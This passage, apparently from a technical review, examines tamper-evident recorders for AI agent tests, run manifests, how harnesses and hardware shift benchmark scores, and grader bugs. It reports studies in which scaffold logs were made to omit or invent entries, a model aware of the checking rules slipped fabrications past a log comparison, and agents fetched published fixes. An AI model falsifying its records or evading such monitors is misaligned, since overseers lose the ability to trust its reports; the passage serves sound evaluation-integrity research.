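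The researchers also replayed five real runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for software repair, and the full system added about 14 microseconds per event. The five runs had only 38 events in total, but other measurements are similar. *AuditWeave* (2026), a recorder for AI-assisted workflows, handled about 44,600 chained events a second on one processor core, or roughly 22 microseconds each. The storage figure is less useful because the artificial events were short, and a single test printout from the calendar run would be many times larger than 512 bytes.

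Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30. The researchers based this on the computation they measured when sending 100 anchors to a blockchain's test network, and on an assumed fee and currency price. At the fees they assumed for the main Ethereum network, the same anchoring would cost $6,885. Batches of 100 may not suit tests of agents, because a short run could end before its batch was full. The five SWE-agent runs averaged fewer than eight events. A tester would have to close a batch at the end of each run, and more often during long runs. On the cheaper network, batches of ten would cost about $23 per 100,000 events.

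For the detection tests, the researchers tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions, eight spread through the interior and two at the end. The chain alone missed edits and deletions at the last event, because no later record held its hash. The tree also covered that event. Only the anchor exposed a fork, or split history. The verifier raised no false alarms.

These results follow almost entirely from the construction. Each 100% is based on ten attempts, and a thousand would have given the same result. The simulated forger also altered entries without recomputing the hashes around them, but a forger who held the whole file would recompute them. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the rates hold only under their assumptions about which evidence survives.

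*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) has the same weakness. Its log, a chain protected by a secret key, exposed all 500 attempts at tampering, including 100 in which the attacker replaced a tag with random characters, but an attacker without the key had no realistic chance of succeeding. Such tests are useful for finding programming mistakes, but they can't show that the design would withstand a competent insider. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening layer for AI agents, states this limit more openly. The same administrators control its log and the program that verifies it, so its chain detects accidents and unprivileged tampering but not a rewrite by an administrator.

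The way Agent Flight Recorder fills its tree needs fixing. If the number of events is not a power of two, the prototype repeats the last event to fill the tree. A batch of events a, b, c becomes a, b, c, c, so it has the same root as a batch in which c happened twice. Certificate Transparency's trees avoid this by allowing uneven branches, as in the six-entry example in the previous section, where N1-4 combines directly with N5-6. A verifier who checks only the root would miss the repeat, but the harm is probably small because each record has its own sequence number, and checking those numbers would reveal it.

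The researchers also tested how easily an investigator could find events in the log. A keyword search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 events, only one of them relevant (a precision of 0.013). A search for delegated actions had a precision of 0.077. Queries on the named fields returned only relevant events. This improvement comes from the fields and appears before the recorder computes any hashes. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, so the gap would probably be smaller against a framework such as Inspect, which already sorts its log by event type.

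### Whether to record the model's reasoning

Agent Flight Recorder stores the action a model proposes and deliberately omits the reasoning that led to it. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning traces vary between providers and versions and raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers from logging them.

This is a reasonable choice for the disputes they have in mind, such as one over a deleted database, where the parties need to know what the agent did and who authorised it. But safety evaluators often need to know why the agent did it. An agent that has forgotten the README warning and one that has decided to ignore it would propose the same edit to `months.py`, and their reasoning may be the only difference between the two runs. A model's reasoning is not always a reliable account of why it acted, but evaluators can allow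 for that only if they can read it.

A model's earlier reasoning can also be an input to its later steps. In MiniMax's tests, M2 scored lower when later requests left out its earlier reasoning. An auditor could not find this kind of fault if the log didn't include reasoning.

The argument from variation seems weak, because a recorder only has to keep the text that arrived in a particular run. The privacy concern is real, but the recorder can already encrypt events and disclose them one at a time. The contractual objection is harder to answer, because the provider's terms may forbid the tester from keeping the reasoning. In that case, the log should at least record that reasoning existed and that the tester left it out.

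### A recorder with replay, and a proposed format

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that saves each run as a folder of ordinary files. It captures the software's calls to the model, which are better evidence than a framework's summary of them. It then signs the folder, obtains a timestamp and adds the run to an append-only tree. Because the agent might plant something harmful in the folder, the recorder treats the contents as untrusted and removes items such as links to other files.

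NovaFabric adds replay and comparison. It can feed the saved model and tool results back through the software, and it stops with an error if the software departs from the record. A tester who has repaired a harness could use this to check how the new version handles an old run without paying for new model calls. By default, an error in the recorder does not stop the agent. This suits a company that needs its agent to keep working, but a test run could finish with a gap in its record.

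The report on NovaFabric contains no new experiments. A companion paper evaluated an earlier release, and the recorder has changed since then. For example, its seal now covers file names as well as file contents. Seyedkazemi Ardebili states that these changes have not gone through the companion paper's tests. The project has 16,721 software tests, but they do not replace measurements on real agent runs.

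*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that any recorder could use. Each record must include the agent's identity and version, the action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. Signatures are optional. The format also has a useful field for whether the software wrote the record before or after the action, since a refusal recorded only afterwards can't prove that a check stopped anything. Another field names the component that wrote the record, and the draft recommends an independent one for agents at higher trust levels.

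The format is much less suitable as a test transcript because its records can contain only hashes of the inputs, outputs and model's reasoning. Someone with the original text can use the hash to prove that it matches, but the hash is of little use if nobody kept the text. Sharif permits a separate store for the raw data, which a tester would need.

Sharif estimates that a signed record takes about 2 milliseconds but does not explain how this was measured. The document is also only a draft, which one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. Version 01 is dated 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. Under the terms on its front page, others may cite it only as "work in progress". An IETF working group has a separate draft that requires tamper-evident audit records, but that is also unfinished.

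### A second recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better cryptography can't provide it. Suppose two runs produce identical logs, but the agent never used the internet in the first and used it once in the second, where the harness left it out. An auditor who has only the log must reach the same verdict on both, and so can't soundly confirm that the agent stayed offline. Signatures and anchors don't help, because they are identical too. One authentic record of a connection is enough to refute the claim, but confirming it takes evidence that the tested party didn't write, such as the log of a gateway through which all traffic must pass.

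Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on real scaffolds, which they call harnesses. They gave aider, a coding tool, a hash chain over its own log and then made aider write false entries. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. The chain was valid in all 28 runs.

They then added a second recorder outside the scaffold. One part sits between the scaffold and the model and logs every request and reply. Another logs process starts and file changes. A program compares the two accounts. Anything missing from the scaffold's log is an omission, and anything that appears only there is a fabrication or a rewrite. The comparison exposed all 28 false logs.

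In a harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed their rules in advance, ran three scaffolds 84 times with GPT-5.5, and made one careful change to a copy of each of 66 logs. The comparison caught 64 of the changes, and the check for invented content flagged none of the 84 originals. These rates are much more informative than those for Agent Flight Recorder, because the design did not guarantee them. In an earlier set of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 had noticed only 49% of such changes by reading the logs, and human readers had noticed 37%.

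The check for omissions correctly flagged some of the original logs. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In this set, 19 of its 28 logs were missing tool calls, with no sign of a gap.

The second recorder has limits. A model that knew the rules got 35 fabrications past the comparison by copying genuine sentences from elsewhere in the log, until the researchers changed one line of code. The tests covered only tasks of seven minutes or less. Whoever runs the second recorder could falsify its log, although the model provider may hold a third copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched. Even so, a second recorder is probably more worthwhile for most testers than a blockchain anchor.

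### What current frameworks do

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it, and only three keep an append-only log. A language model classified the frameworks, quoting the code for each judgement, and a model from another company gave the same result for 15 of the 16.

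Their sample did not include Inspect, the British institute's test framework. As of version 0.3.287 (31 October 2026), Inspect does not appear to chain or sign its logs either. Neither UK AISI's guide to log files nor the latest entries in its *Changelog* (2026) mention such a feature. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, a program can save a log to Amazon's storage service on the condition that nobody has changed the file in the meantime. This stops colleagues from accidentally overwriting each other's work, but it doesn't prevent deliberate edits.

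*PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs*, an add-on from outside the institute, hashes a planned claim before the run. The claim includes the dataset, model version and pass threshold. The hash can expose a tester who changes the threshold afterwards, but it doesn't protect the transcript.

Inspect makes it easier to compare its logs with an outside record. For most major providers, it logs each request's identifier even when it doesn't keep the raw traffic, so an auditor could ask the provider for its copy.

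Recent fixes to Inspect show why this could be necessary. Until version 0.3.284, released on 25 October, the logged input to a model could change if the agent later edited a message. A hash of the finished file would have protected the altered text, while a hash of each event as it happened would probably have revealed the change. Three days later, another release stopped agents' commands from bypassing the transcript recorder. An auditor reading an Inspect log therefore needs to know which version wrote it.

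## Version tags and the measured effect of changing the harness

Besides the recorder's version, an auditor needs many other facts about the software behind a transcript. Before each run starts, the harness writes a *run manifest*, the full list of version tags for that run. Comparing two manifests shows an auditor what differed between the runs, but not how much each difference mattered. Several groups have measured these effects by keeping the model fixed and changing the software or machines around it. Their results range from no effect to tens of points.

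### What the manifest has to specify

The table lists the main items for the calendar run, next to the fields that UK AISI documents for Inspect's log format. In Inspect, a "solver" is the code that runs the agent and a "scorer" is the grader.

| Item | Entry for the calendar run | Field in Inspect's log |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code | Commit of the scaffold; no uncommitted changes | `revision`, with `origin`, `commit` and `dirty` |
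| Container image | Digest of the image | None; `sandbox` has the container type and an optional configuration file |
| Installed packages | Exact version of each | `packages` |
| Task set | Version of the tasks; commit of the calendar library | `task_version`, `dataset` |
| Grader | Commit of the build-and-test script | `scorers`, with their arguments |
| Prompts | Full text of every prompt, including any used for compaction | `task_args` and `solver_args`, if the tester passes prompts in that way |
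| Tool definitions | Name, description and arguments of each tool | None in the header; each model event lists the tools |
| Model | Dated snapshot and provider | `model`, `model_base_url`, `model_args` |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, maximum output | `model_generate_config` |
| Time and token limits | Steps, minutes and tokens allowed | `config`, with `turn_limit`, `time_limit`, `token_limit` and others |
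| Hardware limits | Memory and processors, both reserved and maximum | None, unless the container's configuration file sets them |

The `dirty` field is true if the tester's copy of the code contained uncommitted changes or files that git wasn't tracking. An auditor then can't fully rely on the commit, because the code that ran may differ from it and the field doesn't record how. The simplest precaution is to commit everything before any run whose results will be used. The `revision` field also covers only one repository, but the calendar run needs commits from three.

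The task fields can also miss changes. `task_version` is a label, so it helps only if someone remembers to update it. The `dataset` field contains the name, location, number and identifiers of the tasks, but no hash of their contents. If a benchmark's developer rewrote the instruction for task 17 but kept its identifier, all these fields could stay the same.

A container starts from an *image*, which packages an operating system, a programming language and libraries. The image's *digest* is a hash of its contents. Inspect's log has no dedicated field for the digest, but a tester can record it in the general `metadata` field, along with the hash of the task files and anything else the log is missing.

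### Names that move

Publishers often label their newest image `latest` and move the label with each release. Suppose a tester does the calendar run with `latest` in March and again in May. In April, the publisher moves the label to an image with a newer version of Python that breaks the build script, and the May run fails. The two manifests are identical, so an auditor who compares them would conclude that the software had not changed and would probably blame the model. Such a manifest is arguably worse than none, because it gives the auditor a reason to stop looking for a software change.

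Git branches, package requirements such as "version 2 or later" and undated model names can all refer to different code or models over time. The tester should replace them with a commit, an exact version and a dated model name. Outsiders can't hash a hosted model's files, so they have to trust the provider that a dated name always refers to the same model.

The word "default" can also refer to different settings in different software packages or runs. In a December 2025 newsletter post on why benchmarking is hard, the research group Epoch AI compared four packages that run the same multiple-choice test and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each token. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) left sampling at the defaults of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model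 providers. They warn that the defaults, the choice of provider and the model version can all change between runs.

Recording the requested setting is not always enough. Epoch AI found that Amazon's Bedrock service did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter for one open model, which then performed the same at all three levels. A manifest for those runs would have accurately listed three requested settings, even though none of them took effect.

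A benchmark's name alone doesn't show which version or which tasks were used. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some of the old tasks depended on outside software that had since changed, some had unsuitable resource limits, and some had instructions that didn't match their tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that Epoch runs 484 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, and that developers used 477 for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

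The same page shows version tags in use. On 12 February 2026 Epoch released version 2.0.0 of its test, with a new scaffold, new environments and higher token limits. Scores rose significantly, so Epoch reran the key models and removed older results from its default graph. Epoch then made three smaller releases by 6 March, one of which corrected how the software counted tokens for Google's models. In a note on each, Epoch predicted that existing scores wouldn't change, and a sceptic can check the prediction because each release has its own number.

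### Joining the manifest to the transcript

If the manifest is just another file in the folder, someone can swap it later for the manifest of a different run. The hash chain prevents this if the manifest comes first:

1. Before the first model call, the harness writes the manifest in a fixed format and computes its hash, m.
2. It makes m the first entry in the log, so that h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ m).
3. It sends h₁ to an outside party as an anchor and starts the agent.

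If someone swaps the manifest, its hash no longer matches m, and if they also change m, the hash chain no longer ends at the anchored head. Sending out h₁ immediately also shows that the tester fixed the grader and the limits before knowing the result.

A manifest with a valid hash can still be false, like any other log entry. For example, a harness can record one commit while running another. Honest mistakes are less likely if the program that launches the run reads the tags from the files it loads rather than from a form that a person fills in.

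Settings can also change after the run starts. Inspect lets an operator change limits during a test, and its `config_updates` field records the old and new values, who made the change and when. A function then works out the settings in force at the end. An append-only log would record these changes as later entries and leave the original manifest unchanged.

According to UK AISI's guide, Inspect can resume an interrupted test of many tasks in a new log and reuse the finished runs. If the tester repairs the harness before resuming, the new log could mix runs from two harness versions, so each run should reference its own manifest.

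### Where the 7 points and the 15 points come from

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models have similar ability. In their opening examples, changing only the harness raised a score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, and changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points.

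In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used agents to rewrite another agent's harness. All of the agents ran on GPT-5.4. The starting harness had a single tool, a command line, and scored 69.7%. In each of ten rounds, the software ran all 89 tasks at least twice, one agent diagnosed the failures from the transcripts, and another edited the prompts, tools, memory and control code. The researchers kept the version that scored best, at 77.0%. Every round ended in a git commit, so both scores can be traced to specific versions.

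The new harness was tuned on the same 89 tasks that produced its final score, which inflates the score, and picking the best of ten noisy results inflates it further. On SWE-bench Verified, which was not used for tuning, the new harness scored 75.6% and the old one 75.2%, a difference of two tasks in 500, though the new one used 12% fewer tokens. It gained 5.1 to 10.1 points with three other families of models, but those gains were also measured on the 89 tuning tasks.

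Wang and colleagues had the method improve a harness on 45 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, chose the best version on another 10, and scored that version on the remaining 34. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 gained nothing and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4, for an average change of about zero. They used a weaker version of the method, with five rounds instead of ten and no agent to look for ideas in outside sources. Even so, the 7.3-point gain probably reflects a good fit to those 89 tasks more than a generally better harness.

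The 7-point gap still matters to an auditor, who couldn't explain it if each score were labeled only "GPT-5.4, Terminal-Bench 2". The task version may affect scores almost as much as the harness. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with the same starting harness on version 2.1 and got 75.3% in one comparison and 75.9% in another, about 6 points above Lin and colleagues' 69.7%. Other settings may also have differed, which is hard to check without both manifests.

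The 15 points come from Epoch AI's newsletter post. They are the difference that changing the scaffold made for Kimi K2 Thinking, compared with 11 points for GPT-5. The post refers readers to Epoch's earlier review of the benchmark, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), for more on scaffolds, but the figures can't come from that review because it came out in June 2025, before either model existed. The review has older examples, such as a rise from 62.3% to 70.2% for Claude 3.7 with a custom scaffold. The 15 points are the larger of only two results in the newsletter, so they aren't good evidence of a typical effect.

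Zhang and colleagues ran their own experiment with three models, three harnesses and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness had no way to shorten a long conversation, retry a failed tool call or check the agent's work. The improved harness could do the first two, and the full harness could also check the agent's work and return to an earlier state. Each score is the average of two runs.

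| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Range across harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 points |
| Range across models | 3.0 points | 2.5 points | 5.0 points | |

The variance due to the harness was 7.8 times the variance due to the model, largely because the researchers picked models that sat close together on a leaderboard and harnesses that were deliberately different. They don't claim that the ratio is universal. If the grid had included one weak model, the variance due to the model could easily have been larger than the variance due to the harness.

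They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, though much of that may be chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that repeated scores for the same set-up had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. If that figure is for all 500 tasks, the standard deviation for 100 tasks would be about 3.4 points. The difference between two averages of two runs each would have the same standard deviation. Most of the gaps between models in the table are smaller than this, but the ranges across harnesses are much larger.

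### Forty times the tokens

Vats and Golev reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about scores. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench. They calculated tokens per solved task by dividing the tokens used in all 50 runs by the number of tasks solved.

| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
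|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

Pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose. The agents took a similar number of turns in both, so the difference in token use came from how many tokens they used per turn.

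Goose's token count seems too low to be complete. With Qwen, it comes to about 13,500 tokens per run and 750 per turn. A harness normally resends the conversation with every request, including the system prompt and tool descriptions, and that alone should take more than 750 tokens. Vats and Golev took the totals from each harness's own records. For the other two harnesses, these covered prompts, replies and cached text, while Goose gave only a total with no breakdown. They list accounting differences as one likely cause of the gap, but maintain that the ratio is sound because Goose does report a total.

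A large part of the factor of 40 is probably a difference in logging. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses across ten models on office and software tasks. Goose used an average of 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode 331,000, or 1.3 times as many. Vats and Golev used different tasks, but in their results, too, OpenCode used only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens as OpenHands-SDK, which counts tokens in the same way. An auditor could settle this by adding up the token counts that the provider returned with each reply.

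### Why the estimates of the score difference differ

The small differences in pass rate don't contradict the larger ones found elsewhere, because 50 tasks are too few to measure them precisely. With MiniMax M2.5, the 95% interval for Goose's pass rate relative to OpenCode's runs from 18 points lower to equal. With Qwen, it runs from 12 points lower to 8 points higher. Both intervals include a true pass rate 8 or 10 points lower for Goose.

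The harnesses in Vats and Golev's study were also more alike than those in Zhang and colleagues' study. All three were mature products, and Vats and Golev gave them nearly the same system prompt and the same set of written advice on debugging and testing. Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness lacked features that most products have, and their comparison varied prompts and safeguards that Vats and Golev held constant.

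Compatibility between a model and a harness can matter more than the quality of either. In Yao and colleagues' results, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models, but 39.2 for Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Part of the trouble was that the model chose unsuitable tools. Brand and Denain saw something similar in 2025, when some models often failed to call the tools in Epoch's scaffold at all. (Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, and the best and worst of seven harnesses would differ somewhat by luck alone.)

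The effect of changing the harness also depends on the tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve, which leaves little for a better harness to add. They found much larger effects in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions. When Claude Opus 4.8 could write its own tools and notes during a game, its score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. This harness adapted to each game separately, so the result shows the effect of adaptation during a test, not the difference between two fixed harnesses.

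On coding and office tasks, switching between mature harnesses that suit the model seems to change the score by less than 10 points. A harness that suits the model poorly can lower the score by several times that much. Either difference can exceed the gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard, so scores reported without the harness version are a weak basis for ranking models.

### The machine under the agent

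Container settings can change a score even if the model, scaffold and tasks stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the machines that hosted them.

Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software has one setting for the amount it reserves and another for the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so the software killed any container that briefly went over. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

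Anthropic then ran the same Claude model under six configurations, ranging from this strict limit to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strict limit to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The score barely changed between the strict limit and three times the recommended resources, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. From there to no limit, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. In total, the score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strict limit.

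The last few points came from a change in what the test measured. One task asks the agent to fit a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a strict limit it crashes the container before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed either way. Under the strict limit, a transcript from the first group would show an agent that never got started, and a reader might easily mistake that for incompetence if the manifest didn't list the hardware limits.

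The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems, each run ten times. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, possibly because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it didn't measure this. It recommends that testers specify both the reserved memory and the kill limit, and that readers distrust leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups match.

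The manifest should also record what outside information the agent can access. Cursor, a coding-tool company, found that agents were retrieving published fixes instead of working out their own. When it hid the later git history and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These drops are larger than most differences between harnesses.

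### Regrading stored work

A manifest can help explain why a score changed. In an invented example, a tester finds that a model passes 41 of 100 tasks in June and 52 in July. The manifests for the two runs differ only in the grader's commit, so the tester has reason to check the grader. Without the manifests, the tester might suspect that the provider had quietly improved the model.

The tester doesn't need to run the agent again to find out what the new grader did. The June log contains the final submission for every task, so the tester can feed those submissions to the July grader:

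| | June grader | July grader |
|---|---|---|
| June submissions | 41 | 51 |
| July submissions | Not graded | 52 |

Both columns of the first row show scores for the same June work, so the entire 10-point rise there comes from the change in grader. The June and July submissions differ by only 1 point under the same grader.

Chance alone could have produced the original difference. If the two runs are independent samples, the standard error of the difference between them is

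√(0.41 × 0.59 / 100 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 100) ≈ 0.07

or 7 points. The 95% interval for an 11-point rise is then roughly −3 to 25 points, which includes no change at all. The remaining 1-point difference is far too small to mean anything. Because both runs used the same tasks, a comparison task by task is usually more precise. If 16 tasks went from fail to pass and 5 went the other way, the standard error would be about 4.4 points. Regrading avoids this problem, since it compares two verdicts on the same piece of work and the agent's luck cancels out.

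A net rise of 10 passes could consist of 12 new passes and 2 new failures, and the tester should read all 14 transcripts. Regrading shows that the graders disagree, but someone has to decide which is right. If the grader is a language model, its verdicts may vary, so the tester should also repeat each grading several times. The tester should add the new scores to the log as new entries, with the new grader's commit, and leave the old scores in place.

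This works only if the tester kept what the grader needs. For the calendar run, that means the repository as the agent left it, because the tester couldn't rebuild it from the conversation alone. The method also fails if the agent could see the grader's results while it worked, because a different grader would then have led to different work. Changing a prompt, a tool or a memory limit also affects what the agent does, so the tester has to run the agent again to measure the effect.

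### Replay and rerun

NovaFabric can *replay* a saved run, which means feeding it back through the software without the model making any new choices. A *rerun* starts the task over with new calls to the model, and may differ from the original run as early as the first step.

Replay can't show what the model would have done under other conditions. To retry step 31 of the calendar run with the README text included, the tester replays the first 30 steps to restore the conversation and the container, then puts the text back and has the model generate a new step.

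Inspect can export the task, models, solver and settings from an old log to a file and start a new test from that file. This is a rerun, although UK AISI describes it as a way to reproduce the original run. The tester still has to restore the right commit, packages and container image.

Many testers set a *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices, to try to get the same run twice. This can work for a small program on one machine. With a hosted model, the seed at best fixes the random draws, and the probabilities the model draws from can still change. Computers round off when they add decimals, so the order of addition can affect the last digits. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can change if a provider splits the model across its chips differently or processes a request alongside different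 ones from other customers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in their probabilities can change which one the model picks. If that leads to a different command, the rest of the run may have little in common with the original.

The provider can also update its software or the model. Epoch AI notes that not all providers offer a seed. The model's seed doesn't affect variation from the environment's clocks, network delays and downloads.

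Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied between runs even at temperature 0, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points. At that setting the model should always take the most likely token, so setting a seed should make no difference. The score for a single set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A tester who reruns an old test and gets a score 3 points lower therefore has no good evidence that the original log was false or that the model has changed. It takes several reruns to tell, preferably on different days, and each needs its own manifest.

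## Cases in which a fault in the test passed for the model's behaviour

Evaluators have several times published, or nearly published, findings about a model that faults in their own software had produced. Some faults made agents look more skilled than they were, others made them look less skilled, and at least one could make honest work look like cheating.

### Answers in the prompt

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), based at Princeton University, compares models on many benchmarks with shared test software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. Two of the scaffolds gave agents material from the answers.

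One of the benchmarks, USACO, consists of 307 competitive programming problems. Its scaffold searches a store of earlier material and adds what it finds to the prompt. For 107 of the problems, it added the full solution, probably because of a bug in the search. An agent that submitted such a solution to a hard problem, with little sign of working it out, would look as if it had memorised the answer or cheated.

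The fault affected 35% of the problems, so it could have added at most 35 percentage points to a score, and less for any model that could have solved some of those problems unaided. The text of the prompt is what clears the agent, since its replies alone would look much the same if it had memorised the solutions. HAL recorded every call to the models, but Kapoor and colleagues' automated search of the logs covered only four of the nine benchmarks, which did not include USACO.

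The other leak was in TauBench Airline, the customer-service benchmark in which Kirgis and colleagues found faults in half the tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database and has to follow the airline's written policy. The benchmark's official repository included a "few-shot" agent, meaning one whose prompt contains worked examples. HAL's results seemed to measure how well models could serve customers with that help, but the logs showed that the examples included tasks from the test itself.

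Kapoor and colleagues discovered the leak through automated log analysis after they had paid for the runs. They concluded that it invalidated the results and excluded the scaffold from their analysis. A tester could measure how many points the leak added by comparing scores on the leaked tasks with scores on the rest, before and after removing the examples. This would require a log of the full prompts.

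A run manifest would not have exposed this leak. The scaffold came from the benchmark's own repository, so the manifest would have correctly recorded the official version, which contained the fault.

### A habit that avoided a bug

Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, was testing how well a newer model worked as a data analyst, and it scored nine points higher than its predecessor. According to Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, the gain looked large enough to report to Anthropic's researchers as a real advance in capability, but Buleandra read the transcripts first.

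The newer model tended to add a LIMIT clause to its database queries. This clause caps the number of rows a query returns and is often a sensible way to keep results manageable. In this test, it also happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Arize gives no details of the defect, but the harness may have mishandled large results.

After Buleandra repaired the harness, much of the nine-point gain disappeared. Arize gives no figure for what was left, so the newer model may still have been somewhat better. The transcripts made the correction possible because they contained the queries, and comparing the two models' runs showed where they differed. The final answers alone would have shown only that the newer model got more right.

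Keeping the harness fixed is the usual way to compare models fairly, but here it wasn't enough. If the two manifests differed only in the name of the model, an auditor would naturally attribute the whole gain to the model, and in a narrow sense that would be correct, because the newer model did perform better in that harness. The mistake was to treat the gain as evidence of better data analysis in general, since a customer whose software didn't have the defect would have seen a smaller gain.

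### A pass with no test results

Terminal-Bench's older test runner determines whether an agent has passed by reading the test program's output. It looks for the heading of the results summary, turns the lines below it into a list of results, and passes the run if every result is a pass. *Improving a Coding Agent Harness*, a series of posts on a security blog, points out that the list can be empty. In Python, a check that every item in a list meets a condition returns true when the list is empty, so a run with no test results received the same verdict as one that had passed all its tests.

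The runner treated a missing list as a failure, but the programmers had not anticipated an empty one. The blogger found the fault without a transcript, by having Claude Opus read the benchmark's roughly 13,000 lines of source code. The stored results also make the fault easy to recognise. The results file contains each run's verdict and the list it was based on, so an auditor can search for passes with an empty list.

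A run with no evidence of success gets full marks, which is the largest possible error for a single run. The blogger's demonstration scored 100% on ten tasks without a single test result. The blogger triggered the fault deliberately, and the demonstration was not a leaderboard entry. But the fault could presumably also occur by accident, for example if the test program stopped just after printing the heading.

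The same code had three smaller faults that could also turn a failure into a pass. It counted skipped tests as passes, even when they were skipped because a package was missing. It also counted tests marked as expected failures as passes. When two tests in different files had the same short name, it kept only the later result, which could replace a failure with a pass.

The obvious fix is for the grader to check that the number of results matches the number of tests it was supposed to run. Terminal-Bench's newer runner, Harbor, scores runs differently and doesn't have the empty-list bug.

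### A percentage without a base

METR, a research organisation, estimates the *time horizon* of AI agents. This is the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Many of METR's tasks come from HCAST, a collection of mostly software problems.

In 2025, a bug in the scoring procedure led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on HCAST, according to Kirgis and colleagues, who cite a post by METR on X. They don't say what the 16% is a percentage of. If the model's true success rate was 50%, a rate 16% too low would be 42%, while a rate 16 percentage points too low would be 34%.

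The 16% figure could also refer to the time horizon, although the published estimates don't fit that reading well. METR first estimated Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 113 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists it at 122 minutes on the original set of tasks, a rise of 8%. If 113 minutes had been 16% too low, the corrected figure would have been about 135. Other changes may have cancelled out part of the correction, or the bug may have affected a different estimate. METR's confidence interval for the 122-minute estimate runs from 59 to 252 minutes, so a 16% error in the horizon would be small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

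It is also hard to trace how METR found and fixed the bug. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a dated list of updates, but the scoring bug isn't on it. In January 2026, METR removed 15 tasks from its collection and updated 53 others, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to game or a scoring function had errors. The HCAST bug may have been among those errors.

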